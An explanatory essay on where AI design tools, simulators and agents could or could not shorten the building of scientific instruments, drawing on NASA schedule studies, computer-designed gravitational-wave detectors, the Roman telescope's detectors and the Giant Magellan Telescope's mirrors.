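NASA also questioned 71 managers about 41 instruments for its 2008 Instrument Capability Study. The instruments cost roughly $10 million to more than $100 million and took three to more than six years. *History and Logic Model* (Robbins, Schmidt and White, 2020) reports that about 60% of them were at least five months late and about 70% overran their budgets by a quarter or more. The managers were reporting on their own projects, but their answers fit the schedule records.

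The survey team thought the usual reserve of one month per year of development was too small, and recommended 1.5 to 2 months. For a 32-month plan, that would be a reserve of 4 to 5.5 months, roughly half the average delay that Ringler and colleagues found three years later.

Newer figures for each stage are scarce. NASA began a follow-up to the survey in 2017 and started collecting data in 2020. The summary by Robbins and Schmidt, in *NICS (NASA Instrument Capabilities Study) Instrument Schedule and Cost Study*, gives no new stage lengths, only preliminary findings, such as that dedicated support staff and deputy managers seem to have helped. NASA's *SIB Models & Tools* describes a larger collection of more than 260 past instruments, which the NASA Instrument Cost Model uses to estimate cost and development time from features such as mass, but it gives no averages by stage.

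In the latest GAO assessment, from July 2026, only two of 18 major NASA projects in the building and testing phase reported new delays over the past year, of one month each. One was an experimental aircraft, and the other was a radar satellite that had to wait while its Indian partners investigated a failed launch on another mission. These figures don't necessarily mean that the problem has shrunk.

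However, GAO measures whole projects against dates that NASA sets after preliminary design. Those dates include spare time, so an instrument can run months late without the delay appearing in the total. Several instruments were running late in 2026. Builders of the mass spectrometer for Dragonfly, a lander bound for Saturn's moon Titan, had to remake a power supply board and were working weekends to catch up. The team for MUSE, a solar observatory, moved its integration review from April to September because of late parts. NEO Surveyor, a telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids, had problems with its detectors and with a new test chamber. All three teams still expected to meet their official dates.

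The Roman Space Telescope, by contrast, had finished testing and reached the launch site in June 2026, and its team was aiming to launch two months before the original date.

Like the delays in the 2011 data, the current delays arose while teams were making, assembling and testing hardware. They can't confirm the pattern, though, because the projects GAO described had already finished most of their design work. A new test would need the delivery date and the dates of both design reviews for each of a large group of recent instruments.

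## Concept, simulation and detailed design

Designing a NASA instrument took 20 months on average, and designing CUBES took 44, including its concept study. That time goes into turning a scientific aim into requirements, choosing a layout, simulating it, setting tolerances, drawing the parts and getting the result through reviews. AI systems can now do much of the searching, simulating and drawing. How much calendar time this saves depends on whether each step was held up by thinking, computing, reaching agreement or physical testing.

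### Turning an aim into requirements

A requirement states what the instrument must do in terms that someone can check, usually with a number. For example, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to look for better layouts for detectors of gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime sent out by colliding black holes and other violent events. They first translated each scientific aim into a range of frequencies. To observe exploding stars, a detector has to be sensitive between 200 and 1,000 Hz.

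Writing down such a range is quick, but agreeing on it may not be, because requirements compete with one another and with the budget. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Full Simulations*, had to put a number on one such compromise. They used AI to help design a calorimeter, an array of crystals that measures the energy of particles at a collider, and scored each design as

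signal-to-noise ratio / (cost / $100 million)^0.35

Under this rule, a design that costs twice as much needs a signal-to-noise ratio about 1.27 times as high (2^0.35) to earn the same score. Chung and colleagues chose the exponent to represent one possible preference. In a real collaboration, AI could quickly show which design each value of the exponent leads to, but the physicists who want precision and the agencies that pay for it would still have to agree on a value.

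Negotiation therefore tends to determine how long this step takes in large projects. Its share of the time is hard to estimate because schedules like the one for CUBES include it in the concept study. A single laboratory can often skip the negotiation, because the same few people want the instrument, pay for it and know what their workshop can make.

### How a computer finds a new layout

The gravitational-wave observatory LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two perpendicular arms, each 4 km long, and recombines the light after it has bounced between mirrors. A passing gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton, which alters the recombined light. An instrument that compares beams this way is called an interferometer.

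Designers have traditionally chosen an interferometer's layout from experience and then used a computer to fine-tune it. Human thinking limits the pace, and designers never consider most possible layouts. According to Krenn and colleagues, there are more than 100 million ways to arrange ten mirrors and beam splitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide or combine beams). Testing every arrangement is not feasible, so the researchers turned the choice of layout into a problem of adjusting numbers.

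They began with a general template, a grid of beam splitters with mirrors around each one. Lasers and other light sources feed the grid from three sides, and a detector sits on the fourth. Every component is adjustable. A mirror set to let all the light through has no effect, so gradually changing the settings can turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings.

A simulator called Finesse then calculates how small a signal each version could detect at 100 frequencies in the target range. The program turns the result into a single score. In a simplified form, which Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, use for the same kind of problem, the score is

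L = average of log S(f) over the chosen frequencies f + penalties

Here S(f) is the smallest detectable change in length, as a fraction of the arm's length, so a lower score is better. The penalties apply when a design would put more light on a mirror or sensor than that part can withstand. The allowed range of each setting enforces other limits, such as a maximum length of 4 km.

The optimization then runs about a thousand searches in parallel, each adjusting its settings in whatever direction improves the score until the score stops improving. Good results go into a shared pool, and new searches start mostly from the better ones, with small random changes to help them escape dead ends. Progress came in jumps separated by long flat periods.

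The winning designs are too complicated to build or even to understand, so the program's last step is to prune them. It removes a component, recalculates the sensitivity and leaves the component out if the sensitivity barely changes. Krenn and colleagues then simplified three designs further by hand, in one case giving up half the sensitivity for a simpler layout.

They compared the designs with Voyager, a proposed next-generation version of LIGO, after optimizing more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range. A design that still outperformed Voyager had to have a better layout, not just better settings.

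| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs that beat Voyager | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Merging neutron stars | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

Krenn and colleagues usually give the total as 50, although these groups add up to 59. The largest gains apply only at the best frequency in each range. The best design is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimized Voyager over the range for merging neutron stars. It could therefore detect the same event 4.1 times as far away and cover about 69 times (4.1³) the volume of space.

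Nobody appears to have built any of these detectors, which is unsurprising given that LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection. Researchers have built smaller computer-designed experiments. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes one from Krenn's group, a simpler way to entangle two particles of light that have never met, so that they share a single quantum state. A team at Nanjing University built it and confirmed in December 2024 that it worked. *Artificial intelligence for quantum computing*, a review article, mentions superconducting circuits that researchers found with AI and then demonstrated.

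The detector search used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about two months on a thousand processors. Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist and co-author of the search, told Quanta Magazine that the first designs were incomprehensible, and that his team needed months to understand what one of the cleaned-up designs did. That design sent the light around an extra ring 3 km long, which probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that such ideas would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive from the start. The gains in the table are far larger, but they are for a different detector.

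So automated search removes much of the thinking before the computation and adds some after it. The net saving is larger for small problems. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* describes how Krenn, then a student, and his research group could not find a setup for a quantum experiment. He spent a few hours writing a search program, left it running overnight and had a proposed solution in the morning.

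*Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (2026), a review published in *Nature* on 2 September, covers this shift from tuning a handful of settings to proposing new layouts. The University of Vienna summarizes its conclusion as a clear yes, AI can develop new ideas for experiments. Krenn and colleagues expect the method to work wherever there are a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined score. Many instruments have enough possible designs, but the requirements for the simulator and score are harder to meet.

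### Speeding up the simulator

Running the simulator takes most of the computing time in such a search. A neural surrogate is a neural network trained on many simulator runs to predict the simulator's output much faster. Developers of nanophotonic devices, which control light with tiny structures, already use surrogates. Once trained, a surrogate can predict within microseconds how such a device responds to light, according to *Inverse design of nanophotonic devices enabled by optimization algorithms and deep learning*.

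Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a neural network as a surrogate for Finesse. They started with a million random detector designs, fewer than 5% of which stayed within the limits on light power. They then used the surrogate to improve 200,000 designs. One reason the surrogate is faster is that it directly gives the best direction in which to change all the settings, whereas Finesse has to run repeatedly to estimate it. They checked the improved designs in Finesse, added the results to the training data and repeated the process for five rounds. The table shows how long each method took to reach the same sensitivity. The surrogate method's time is the total for ordinary and graphics processors.

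| Grid | Adjustable settings | Simulator alone | With surrogate | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 1.3 |
| 2 × 2 | 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | 3.3 |
| 3 × 3 | 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | 9.5 |

The advantage grows with the size of the problem. The simulator alone needed 5.5 million runs for the smallest grid and 25.6 million for the largest, while the surrogate method needed 2.2 million for each. The group simplified these tests by fixing the orientation of the beam splitters and the position of the detector in advance.

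A tenfold faster search shortens only part of the design work. If a search takes two months and understanding its result takes four, cutting the search to six days shortens the total from 6 months to 4.2. Checking designs in Finesse catches only the surrogate's mistakes. If the Finesse calculation leaves something out, the surrogate will leave it out too.

### Language models that run the design study

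The searches described so far still need people to write the template, connect the simulator, define the score and interpret the result. Newer systems use language models for parts of this work. One, developed by Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues, writes a program that generates a whole family of quantum experiments (University of Tübingen, *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*). Researchers can read the program, see the general rule and apply it to new cases. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in *Meta-design* that several of the resulting setups produced the desired quantum states in tests, some of them through previously unknown constructions. A readable rule ought to shorten the months of interpretation that Adhikari's team needed, though it is too early to say by how much. AI-Mandel, a system by Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025), starts even earlier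 by generating the ideas for quantum experiments, including new variations of quantum teleportation.

Other systems are agents, meaning language models that use software tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an agent that reads a request or a published paper, builds a simulation of a particle detector and tries out changes. In one test, the task was to design a detector that identifies muons by stopping other particles, such as pions, in layers of iron. In 2.6 hours the agent compared three versions and found that thickening each layer from 20 to 30 cm raised its measure of pion rejection from 1.72 to 12.75. It also noted a strange result for a cylindrical version but did not investigate it.

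The most revealing tests involved two existing detectors. Both contain liquid argon, which gives off light when a particle passes through. Hill and Ryoo had the agent take each design from a published paper but ignore the measured performance. For ProtoDUNE, a prototype neutrino detector, the simulated light signal was 653 photoelectrons per MeV of energy, about 340 times the measurement of 1.9 that Hill and Ryoo cite. For DarkSide-50, a dark matter detector, the simulated signal was 1,479, less than a fifth of the about 8,000 that the real detector had achieved. The simulated DarkSide-50 also had 75 light sensors, while the real one has 38.

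Hill and Ryoo describe the ProtoDUNE figures as upper bounds. They stress that the agent's main suggestion, to add more light sensors, matches what both collaborations later did. This is a fair point, because a comparison between two designs can be right even if the simulator is badly wrong about both. But a simulator that is wrong by a factor of 340 can't be used to decide whether a detector will meet a numerical requirement. The suggestion is also unsurprising, since more sensors catch more light. Hill and Ryoo acknowledge that the agent's proposals follow well-understood principles and that it ignored cost, schedule and engineering limits.

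Simulations can be far more accurate when the physics is familiar and the model is detailed. The light sheet of the Altair microscope, for example, was about 8% thicker than predicted.

Chung and colleagues gave their agent a more detailed simulation and a narrower task. In each run, the language model Claude Fable 5.1 chose 48 calorimeter shapes to simulate, using earlier results to pick the next ones. In all three runs it settled on crystals 5 cm wide with a front segment 10 cm long, which matched the best of all the shapes the group had simulated. Its choice for a third dimension varied between runs, but the simulation couldn't distinguish between those values. The agent saved computing time by choosing its trials well, but the group still needed expert physicists to keep it to designs that someone could build.

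Their system also retuned two settings of the analysis software for every shape. Teams usually finish the hardware design first and adjust the software afterwards. *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues, 2026) shows when that order fails. Suppose a sensor has two kinds of noise, one that grows with the signal and one that doesn't, and every design that reduces one increases the other. The best sensor then depends on which noise the software removes better, so the team has to choose the sensor and the software together. Designing both together replaces two successive tasks with one larger computation, which suits AI well if the simulator is fast enough.

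### Tolerances and drawings

A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from its drawing. Setting tolerances takes some thought but usually little computing, as when Altair's designers simulated random machining errors. The sizes of the errors have to come from the workshop or the supplier.

Computer-optimized designs especially need to be tested with realistic imperfections, because the highest score may depend on ideal conditions. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the University of Maryland, where an agent searched for better sequences of control pulses for quantum sensors. The top-scoring sequence had a simulated error 753 times smaller than a published one. But when the group gave each atom-sized sensor a slightly different local field, as in a real material, the top-scoring sequence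 did worse than the published one. Another sequence scored lower, but its error stayed at least 15 times smaller than the published sequence's over most of the range tested. The agent had already warned that the top-scoring sequence did poorly in other robustness tests.

The same group has taken a piece of hardware from an idea to fabrication files. They wanted to use a flake of boron nitride, a crystal whose atomic defects respond to magnetic fields, as a sensor in almost zero field. They needed a waveguide, here a copper pattern on a circuit board, to deliver microwaves with a rotating field to the flake. Another group had published the idea of a cross-shaped waveguide, but not in enough detail to copy.

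Reed and colleagues fixed the score before the agent started. It was the strength of the rotating field at the flake for a given amplifier power. Designs also had to pass four checks based on the laboratory's equipment:

- Copper lines and gaps had to be at least 100 micrometers wide, the limit of the in-house milling machine.
- The board had to fit within 50.8 mm.
- No metal could block the view of the flake from above.
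- One 16-watt amplifier had to be enough.

The agent worked for six days and ran 418 simulations of 313 different designs, once running for 27 hours without supervision. The researchers checked in periodically and twice had to correct its physics. The final cross produced a field 2.7 times as strong as the best design from the agent's first round. The agent also found that a 1 mm hole in the copper on the back of the board strengthened the field by 3 to 15%. The cross reflects 81% of the power, and none of the 4,896 matching circuits the agent tried prevented this, so the design includes an extra component to deal with the reflected power.

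The simulations took about 140 hours in total, and the work took six days, or 144 hours. If the simulations ran one after another, they determined how long the work took. A faster simulator, or several running at once, could then have saved days, but a faster language model would have saved little. No hand-made design of the same waveguide seems to exist for comparison, so nobody can say how much time the agent saved.

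Agents can also draw some parts. *From Prompt to Prototype* (2026) describes an agent that designed an antenna and amplifier for a radio receiver, laid out the circuit board and produced a complete set of fabrication files. The agent wrote commands for professional design programs, which made drawing a kind of coding. Circuit boards suit this approach because they are mostly flat and factories accept standard files. Mounts and housings that must fit together in three dimensions may be harder to automate, since Reed and colleagues list errors in spatial reasoning among the weaknesses of language models.

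Someone other than the agent should calculate the final score, whatever part the agent is designing. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a set of engineering tests for AI agents, does this routinely. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had 120 minutes and 40 trial runs to design an optical chip that separates four wavelengths of light. The test software then rebuilt the chip layout from the submitted code and measured its performance without relying on any figures from the agent.

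### Passing reviews

Reviews depend mostly on other people's time. The designers write documents, a panel reads them and asks questions, the designers respond, and a council or funding agency may then have to approve the next stage. In the CUBES project, approval and the contract took 8 of the 52 months (15%) between the start of the funded study and the final design review. If the ten months between that review and ESO's announcement also went into settling the panel's points, the share rises to 18 of 62 months (29%). Neither figure includes the time spent preparing for reviews.

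Using AI for design work could shorten the preparation for a review, and quick, thorough answers to the panel's questions might avoid a second round. AI would save the panel itself less time, because its members would still have to read everything and might receive more documents if writing them became effortless. An unfamiliar layout could even slow a review down, since a panel would probably ask for more evidence before approving a detector that its own designers needed months to understand.

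Skipping reviews would save time only if they never found problems. A review led to a change in the CUBES camera design, for example, and changing a drawing is much cheaper than remaking a finished metal part. AI reviewers could look for problems every day instead of every year or two, but the organization paying for the instrument would still have to decide how much to trust them.

### How designs fail and when to build a prototype

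In the detector search, the simulated comparisons with Voyager included quantum noise and laser noise but left out an important source, the thermal noise caused by tiny random motions in the mirror coatings. Krenn and colleagues calculated that separately, after simplifying their designs, and found it unacceptably high in designs with mirrors very close together. They raised the minimum distance between mirrors from 10 cm to 5 m, which allows a wider beam and so reduces the noise, and optimized the designs again. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

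An optimizer is good at exploiting such gaps. When Krenn and colleagues calculated the sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search found useless designs that were extremely sensitive only at those frequencies. Recalculating at other frequencies reveals the problem. An omitted source of noise is harder to catch, because someone has to think of it, use a more complete simulator or measure a real device.

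Designs can also call for parts that nobody can make. Some of the Maryland agent's waveguide designs needed a board material that the laboratory could not order or lines too fine for its milling machine. Automatic checks ruled them out without adding calendar time. The delay is longer if nobody notices the problem until a supplier declines to quote. Automatic checks can also miss problems. Many of the detector designs use two separate lasers that must stay precisely synchronized, which may be beyond current technology. Krenn and colleagues suggest splitting the light of a single laser instead.

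Requirements can change even when the design is sound. Users of the mesoSPIM microscope asked for room for larger samples, which no simulation of the old version could have predicted. Developers learn about such changes by talking to users, sponsors and the people responsible for neighboring equipment. Automated design helps because repeating a search with a new requirement may take only days, but it helps less once the workshop has started making parts.

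Designers have to build a prototype instead of relying on simulation when the answer depends on something that nobody has measured well enough. This was true of the grating for CUBES and would be true of the coatings for a new gravitational-wave detector. Parts also need a physical test if they vary from one copy to the next or are used in unfamiliar conditions, as the old mesoSPIM's lens was when its light passed through liquid.

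When simulation might be enough, whether to build a prototype depends on how likely it is to reveal a serious fault. Suppose a prototype would delay the project by 3 months and would reveal a fault, if there is one, that would otherwise take 9 months to fix. Building it saves time on average if the chance of the fault is greater than 3/9, or one in three. AI design labor can lower that chance by checking more possibilities, and it can produce the prototype's drawings sooner, but making and testing the prototype still take as long. The Maryland waveguide is small enough that the group can make the whole device instead of a prototype. As of October 2026 they were doing so, and all its performance figures still came from simulation.

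## Making and buying the parts

Once the drawings are ready, the project depends on workshops and suppliers. A part's lead time has four components. Process time is how long the manufacturing steps take, such as melting, cooling, polishing, depositing a layer or etching it. The supplier's queue is the wait before those steps begin. Inspection takes time after them, and if the part fails, the supplier has to repeat the process. For a single part made one copy at a time, the average lead time is

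queue + (process time + inspection time) / yield

where the yield is the fraction of copies that pass. Suppose the queue is 8 weeks, the process takes 4, inspection takes 1 and half the copies fail. The average lead time is then 8 + 5/0.5 = 18 weeks. If the buyer orders three copies and the supplier can make them side by side, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one good copy will be ready after 13 weeks.

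| Component | Money | Parallel orders | Better planning | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process time | Helps only if it buys a different process | Help with a set of parts, not with a single one | Lets other work continue meanwhile | Helps by finding a design or recipe that needs less time |
| Queue | Buys priority or another machine | Help if there is a second supplier | Reserves a place early | Finishes the drawings sooner |
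| Inspection | Buys more test equipment | Help if the equipment can test several parts at once | Schedules tests early | Speeds up the analysis but not the measurement |
| Repeats | Pays for extra copies | Provide spares at the same time | Uses trial batches to find faults | May raise the yield |

A useful test of a claimed bottleneck is whether the part would arrive sooner if the buyer paid ten times as much. A flat aluminum plate takes hours or days to cut, so if the lead time is 12 weeks, most of that is probably time in a queue, which a much higher price would shorten. If more money wouldn't help, either the process is already as fast as physics allows or nobody yet knows a faster method. AI might find a faster method, but it can't change how fast a given piece of glass can safely cool.

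### The detectors of the Roman Space Telescope

The main camera of NASA's Roman Space Telescope has 18 infrared detectors, each with about 16 million pixels. *Wide-Field InfraRed Survey Telescope-Astrophysics Focused Telescope Assets WFIRST-AFTA 2015 Report* (Spergel, Gehrels and colleagues, 2015), a plan for the mission under its earlier name, described the detectors as the camera's only subsystem with an unusually long lead time. It allowed 43 months from the start of detector fabrication to the end of testing with the electronics. It allowed only 42.5 months for the final design, construction and testing of the whole camera, so the supplier had to start making detectors while the camera was still in preliminary design.

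*Properties and characteristics of the WFIRST H4RG-10 detectors* (Mosby, Rauscher and colleagues, 2020) describes how the supplier, Teledyne, makes the detectors. Teledyne grows a thin layer of mercury cadmium telluride, which converts infrared light into electric charge, on a base crystal whose atoms are similarly spaced. It then joins the layer to a silicon chip that reads out the charge, using a tiny drop of the soft metal indium for each pixel. Finally, it removes the base crystal and adds an antireflection coating.

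Finding a good recipe for the Roman Space Telescope's detectors took longer than making them. In *Characterization of the H4RG-10s of the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope*, Mosby (2026), the mission's detector scientist, dates the development program from 2008, ten years before production for the telescope began. Four of the six trial detectors in an early batch worked well enough for detailed tests. The project then made trial detectors divided into 16 sections, with two sections for each of eight pixel designs, so it could compare all eight in a single production run.

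AI could help choose which designs to include in such a run and learn more from the results. It could not have replaced the runs with simulation, because some important effects were poorly understood, such as persistence, a faint afterimage of earlier exposures.

In 2018 NASA ordered 72 detectors for about $23 million, under a contract that ran from June 2018 to October 2020. Teledyne (2021) describes its task as supplying 24 detectors of flight quality, 18 for the camera and 6 spares. That would require a yield of one in three, but the 2015 plan had only required the trial batches to exceed 20%. By April 2020, six of the 24 detectors that had passed Teledyne's first cold test had also passed NASA's acceptance tests, a yield of 25%. At that rate, 72 detectors would provide an average of 18 good ones, enough for the camera but with no spares, and there was almost an even chance of getting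 fewer than 18. Getting 24 would take about 96 detectors. The team eventually tested more than 100 and accepted 28.

| Event | Date | Months since the contract began |
|---|---|---|
| Contract begins | June 2018 | 0 |
| First six detectors accepted | By April 2020 | 22 |
| All 28 good detectors delivered | By December 2021 | 42 |
| Test of the assembled detectors reveals a fault | December 2022 | 54 |
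| Test after repair | April 2023 | 58 |

If fabrication began with the contract, the work took 58 months instead of the planned 43. Mosby (2026) does date the start of production to 2018, but the 2020 paper dates it to 2019, which would make the total at most 51 months.

Much of the inspection time was unavoidable. A good pixel produces about 0.001 electrons per second in the dark, so it collects only about seven electrons in one of the two-hour exposures that Mosby and colleagues used. Faster software would not shorten those exposures. Checking that a detector's readings stay within 1% over seven days also takes seven days. Other tests were limited by equipment. The team tested the accepted detectors with flight-like electronics four at a time, which means seven rounds for 28 detectors. A second set of equipment would have reduced that to four rounds.

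The spares saved time when three of the 18 detectors showed more dark current (signal without light) in the December 2022 test than they had when accepted. The team replaced them with spares and tested the assembly again four months later. Without spares, the team would have needed new detectors, and the first six had taken up to 22 months. A review board identified a possible cause and recommended running the detectors colder, so they now operate at about 89 kelvins instead of 95.

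Ten times the money would probably have delivered the detectors sooner, by paying for more production runs and test equipment. It might not have finished the camera any earlier, because Teledyne says the detectors arrived before the camera needed them, even though deliveries finished up to 13 months after the original contract was due to end. Either the schedule had time to spare or the dates when the camera needed the detectors had also moved. The assembled detectors went to the camera's builder in May 2023, as Balzer (2023) reported for NASA. The telescope is now in space, and its camera has received its first starlight (Kovac, *NASA’s Nancy Grace Roman Telescope glimpses its first cosmic light*).

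### Custom chips

Roman's detectors use a readout chip that NASA and the US Naval Observatory had already developed for another satellite. If an instrument needs a new chip, a fabrication plant has to build it layer by layer, with repeated coating, exposure, etching and cleaning. As a rule of thumb, each patterned layer takes one to two days, so a chip with 25 of them would take about four to seven weeks. Packaging and testing would add several more weeks.

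Small buyers often share a silicon wafer with other customers because a production run of their own is expensive. The plant starts these shared runs on fixed dates. If runs start every three months, a finished design waits six weeks on average. AI that finishes the design a week earlier will usually save nothing, but it saves three months if the buyer can then join an earlier run. It could save more by finding a mistake before manufacture, since correcting one afterwards requires another run.

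A customer who paid ten times as much could get a separate run and priority at each machine. That would remove most of the waiting, but the plant would still have to make the layers one after another.

### The mirrors of the Giant Magellan Telescope

The Giant Magellan Telescope, under construction in Chile, needs seven mirrors, each 8.4 meters across. The University of Arizona's mirror laboratory casts them in a rotating furnace, which spins the molten glass into a curve. For the sixth mirror, the furnace began heating about 20 tons of glass on 1 March 2021 and started rotating four days later, according to Space.com's *Giant Magellan Telescope project casts sixth mirror*. About a week into the casting, TechSpot's *The sixth monolithic mirror for the GMT has been cast* reported that the glass needed another two months to cool, then two years of polishing and two of finishing work.

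The laboratory closed the furnace on the seventh mirror in September 2023. McDonald Observatory's *The Giant Magellan Telescope’s Final Mirror Fabrication Begins* describes a four-year process, which would end in late 2027. Space.com's *Giant Magellan Telescope project casts 7th and final mirror (photos)* gives four months for cooling, which is twice the earlier figure but only about 8% of the four years.

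Each piece of glass has a minimum safe cooling time. If it cools too quickly, the outside shrinks before the inside, and the stress can crack it or leave it permanently strained. For the same stress, the cooling time grows with the square of the thickness, so a plate half as thick can cool in about a quarter of the time. A designer can therefore shorten the cooling by choosing thinner glass, as long as the mirror stays stiff enough.

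Polishing takes far longer because the surface has to be accurate to about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. In each round, technicians remove a little glass, measure the surface and decide where to polish next. AI might reduce the number of rounds by planning them better, but the machine would still have to remove the glass.

When the laboratory cast the sixth mirror, Universe Today's *The Giant Magellan Telescope's 6th Mirror has Just Been Cast* reported how far the others had got:

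| Mirror | Casting | State in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Before November 2017 | Finished and in storage |
| Third | Before November 2017 | More than half finished |
| Fourth | Before November 2017 | Rear surface polished |
| Fifth | November 2017 | In production |
| Sixth | March 2021 | In the furnace |
| Seventh | September 2023 | Not yet cast |

The fourth mirror had been out of the furnace for more than three years, yet the laboratory had polished only its rear. The mirror almost certainly spent some of that time waiting, more likely for polishing machines, staff or money than for the furnace. Each mirror occupies the furnace for about four months, plus the time to prepare the mold, but 40 months passed between the fifth and sixth castings and 30 between the sixth and seventh. A second furnace would probably have saved little time.

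Seven mirrors at four years each would take 28 years if made one after another, or four years if made all at once. The project started in 2005, according to TechSpot, so it will have taken about 22 years if the seventh mirror is finished on time. With ten times the money, the project could not safely have cooled each mirror much faster, but it could have paid for more polishing machines and finished the set years earlier. That might not have brought the telescope forward, because the first two mirrors were already waiting in storage. The Giant Magellan Telescope project has since used a finished mirror to test a prototype of the mirrors' support system.

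### Ordering before the design is final

A project can save time by ordering parts with long lead times while design continues, as the CUBES consortium did. It reviewed the detectors 15 months before the planned date of the final design review, and the optics 11 months before. According to Genoni and colleagues, it could then start buying the detectors, gratings, spectrograph optics and slicers (sets of small mirrors that cut the telescope's image into strips). These parts were all critical to performance, hard to make and slow to arrive.

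A part ordered early may become useless if the design later changes. Suppose a project orders a grating 11 months early, the grating costs $500,000, and there is a 20% chance that a design change will make it useless. On average, ordering early brings the grating forward by 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 months and wastes 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000. If the design does change, the project can reorder after the final review, when it would otherwise have placed its first order. It loses time only if the supplier is still busy with the first grating or if the designers spend months trying to make an unsuitable part fit.

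Designers can reduce this risk by first settling the features that affect the part. They also need to know what the supplier can promise. The CUBES team asked coating suppliers for both the performance they expected and the minimum they would guarantee. The team therefore knew in advance that if every coating only met its minimum, the instrument's efficiency would fall short of the requirement by less than 1% at the two ends of its wavelength range.

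Early ordering also reduces the time AI could save on design. By the consortium's dates, detailed design took 22 months, but the detector review came 7 months in and the optics review 11 months in. If AI had done the detailed design instantly, the consortium could have ordered the detector only 7 months sooner and the optics 11 months sooner. If one of these parts determined the delivery date, the project would save only that much time. AI could still help designers settle the relevant features earlier or check that a planned change will not affect a part already on order.

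Builders can also use temporary parts to proceed with some assembly before the slowest parts arrive, although they have to repeat some checks afterwards. The CUBES team plans to begin assembly before the slicer arrives and to test the other optics with temporary detectors. Spergel and colleagues planned to align Roman's camera with a trial set of visible-light detectors before installing the infrared ones.

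### Parts that only one supplier makes

All of these cases involve specialized suppliers, and sometimes there is only one. Smee and Hill wrote in 2020 that Teledyne had a monopoly on science-grade detectors of the type Roman uses. It had also bought two makers of the silicon detectors common in visible-light astronomy. Only one company, Kaiser Optical Systems, made large holographic gratings of sufficient quality. Its gratings were efficient but distorted the light enough to cause problems, and instrument builders had to accept this because they had no adequate alternative. A second company's gratings were generally less efficient, and a university laboratory made only small ones for its own researchers and their collaborators.

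Smee and Hill blame the small market. Astronomers want only a few large, technically demanding parts, and sales of these rarely cover the cost of the equipment needed to make them. For the gratings, the laser for the large exposure system was so expensive that sales to astronomers could not justify an upgrade. Smee and Hill also warn that quality can change sharply when a supplier's staff or management priorities change.

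With a single supplier, the result of the ten-times test can differ between one buyer and the whole field. One observatory might pay to move up the queue, but another's order would then arrive later. Adding capacity takes longer because a new supplier needs equipment, staff and a working recipe. Roman's recipe took ten years to develop, and Teledyne keeps the details of its surface treatment secret. AI might shorten the search for an equivalent recipe, but a new supplier would still have to make and test trial batches.

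Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by using two small gratings instead of one large one, or by choosing a detector that several instruments already use. An automated design search could include suppliers and delivery times in its score. It would then rank a slightly less sensitive instrument higher if its parts would arrive a year sooner and the buyer thought the trade worthwhile.

### Automated manufacture

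Automated manufacture helps most when it removes a queue or repeats a task many times. 3D printing can remove the queue for simple parts, such as the Altair microscope's first sample chamber. A laboratory with its own printer can often have a new version of a plastic part the next day, but precise metal parts like Altair's baseplate still go to a machine shop. In 2020, Smee and Hill judged from experience that skilled machinists within the instrument group were irreplaceable for critical parts, but they did not compare them with current machines.

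Each of Roman's detectors needs 16 million indium drops, 10 micrometers apart. Automated equipment has to place them, because nobody could do it by hand. Even with this automation, only about a quarter of the detectors passed. Increasing that fraction would have helped more than speeding up the production of each detector.

Robotic assembly should also suit repeated units better than single instruments. The plan for Roman's camera used 18 identical sets of detector, cable and electronics, so one robot program could have served for all of them. With a one-off instrument, setting up the robot may take longer than assembling the parts by hand. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI on experiments now under construction and eventually designing future ones around it. The paper presents a vision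 for the field and does not measure time saved. A convincing study would compare the same part's full lead time, including queues and failed copies, before and after automation.

Automated inspection could save time by catching faults before the supplier completes the expensive steps. About 16% of the Roman detectors exceeded the limit on typical dark current, and most of those came from poorer base crystals. If software had identified every such crystal in advance, Teledyne could have avoided wasting up to about one detector in six. It would have had fewer detectors to remake, but each good one would have taken just as long to make.

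## Assembling, debugging and commissioning

Parts that pass every test on their own can still fail when put together. Builders then have to find the fault, fix it and test again, usually several times. Most of the delay on the NASA instruments came after the final design review. AI can now do some of the diagnosis and tuning faster than people, but it does much less to shorten the wait for a remade part or the weeks it takes to cool a telescope for another test.

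### Why faults appear only when parts meet

Suppliers usually test a part without the parts that will surround it. An instrument with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts (10 × 9 / 2) that could disturb each other, and one with 20 parts has 190. For example, a pump may shake a mirror, or a power supply may add a hum to a sensor's signal. Two plates may each be within tolerance but too thick when stacked.

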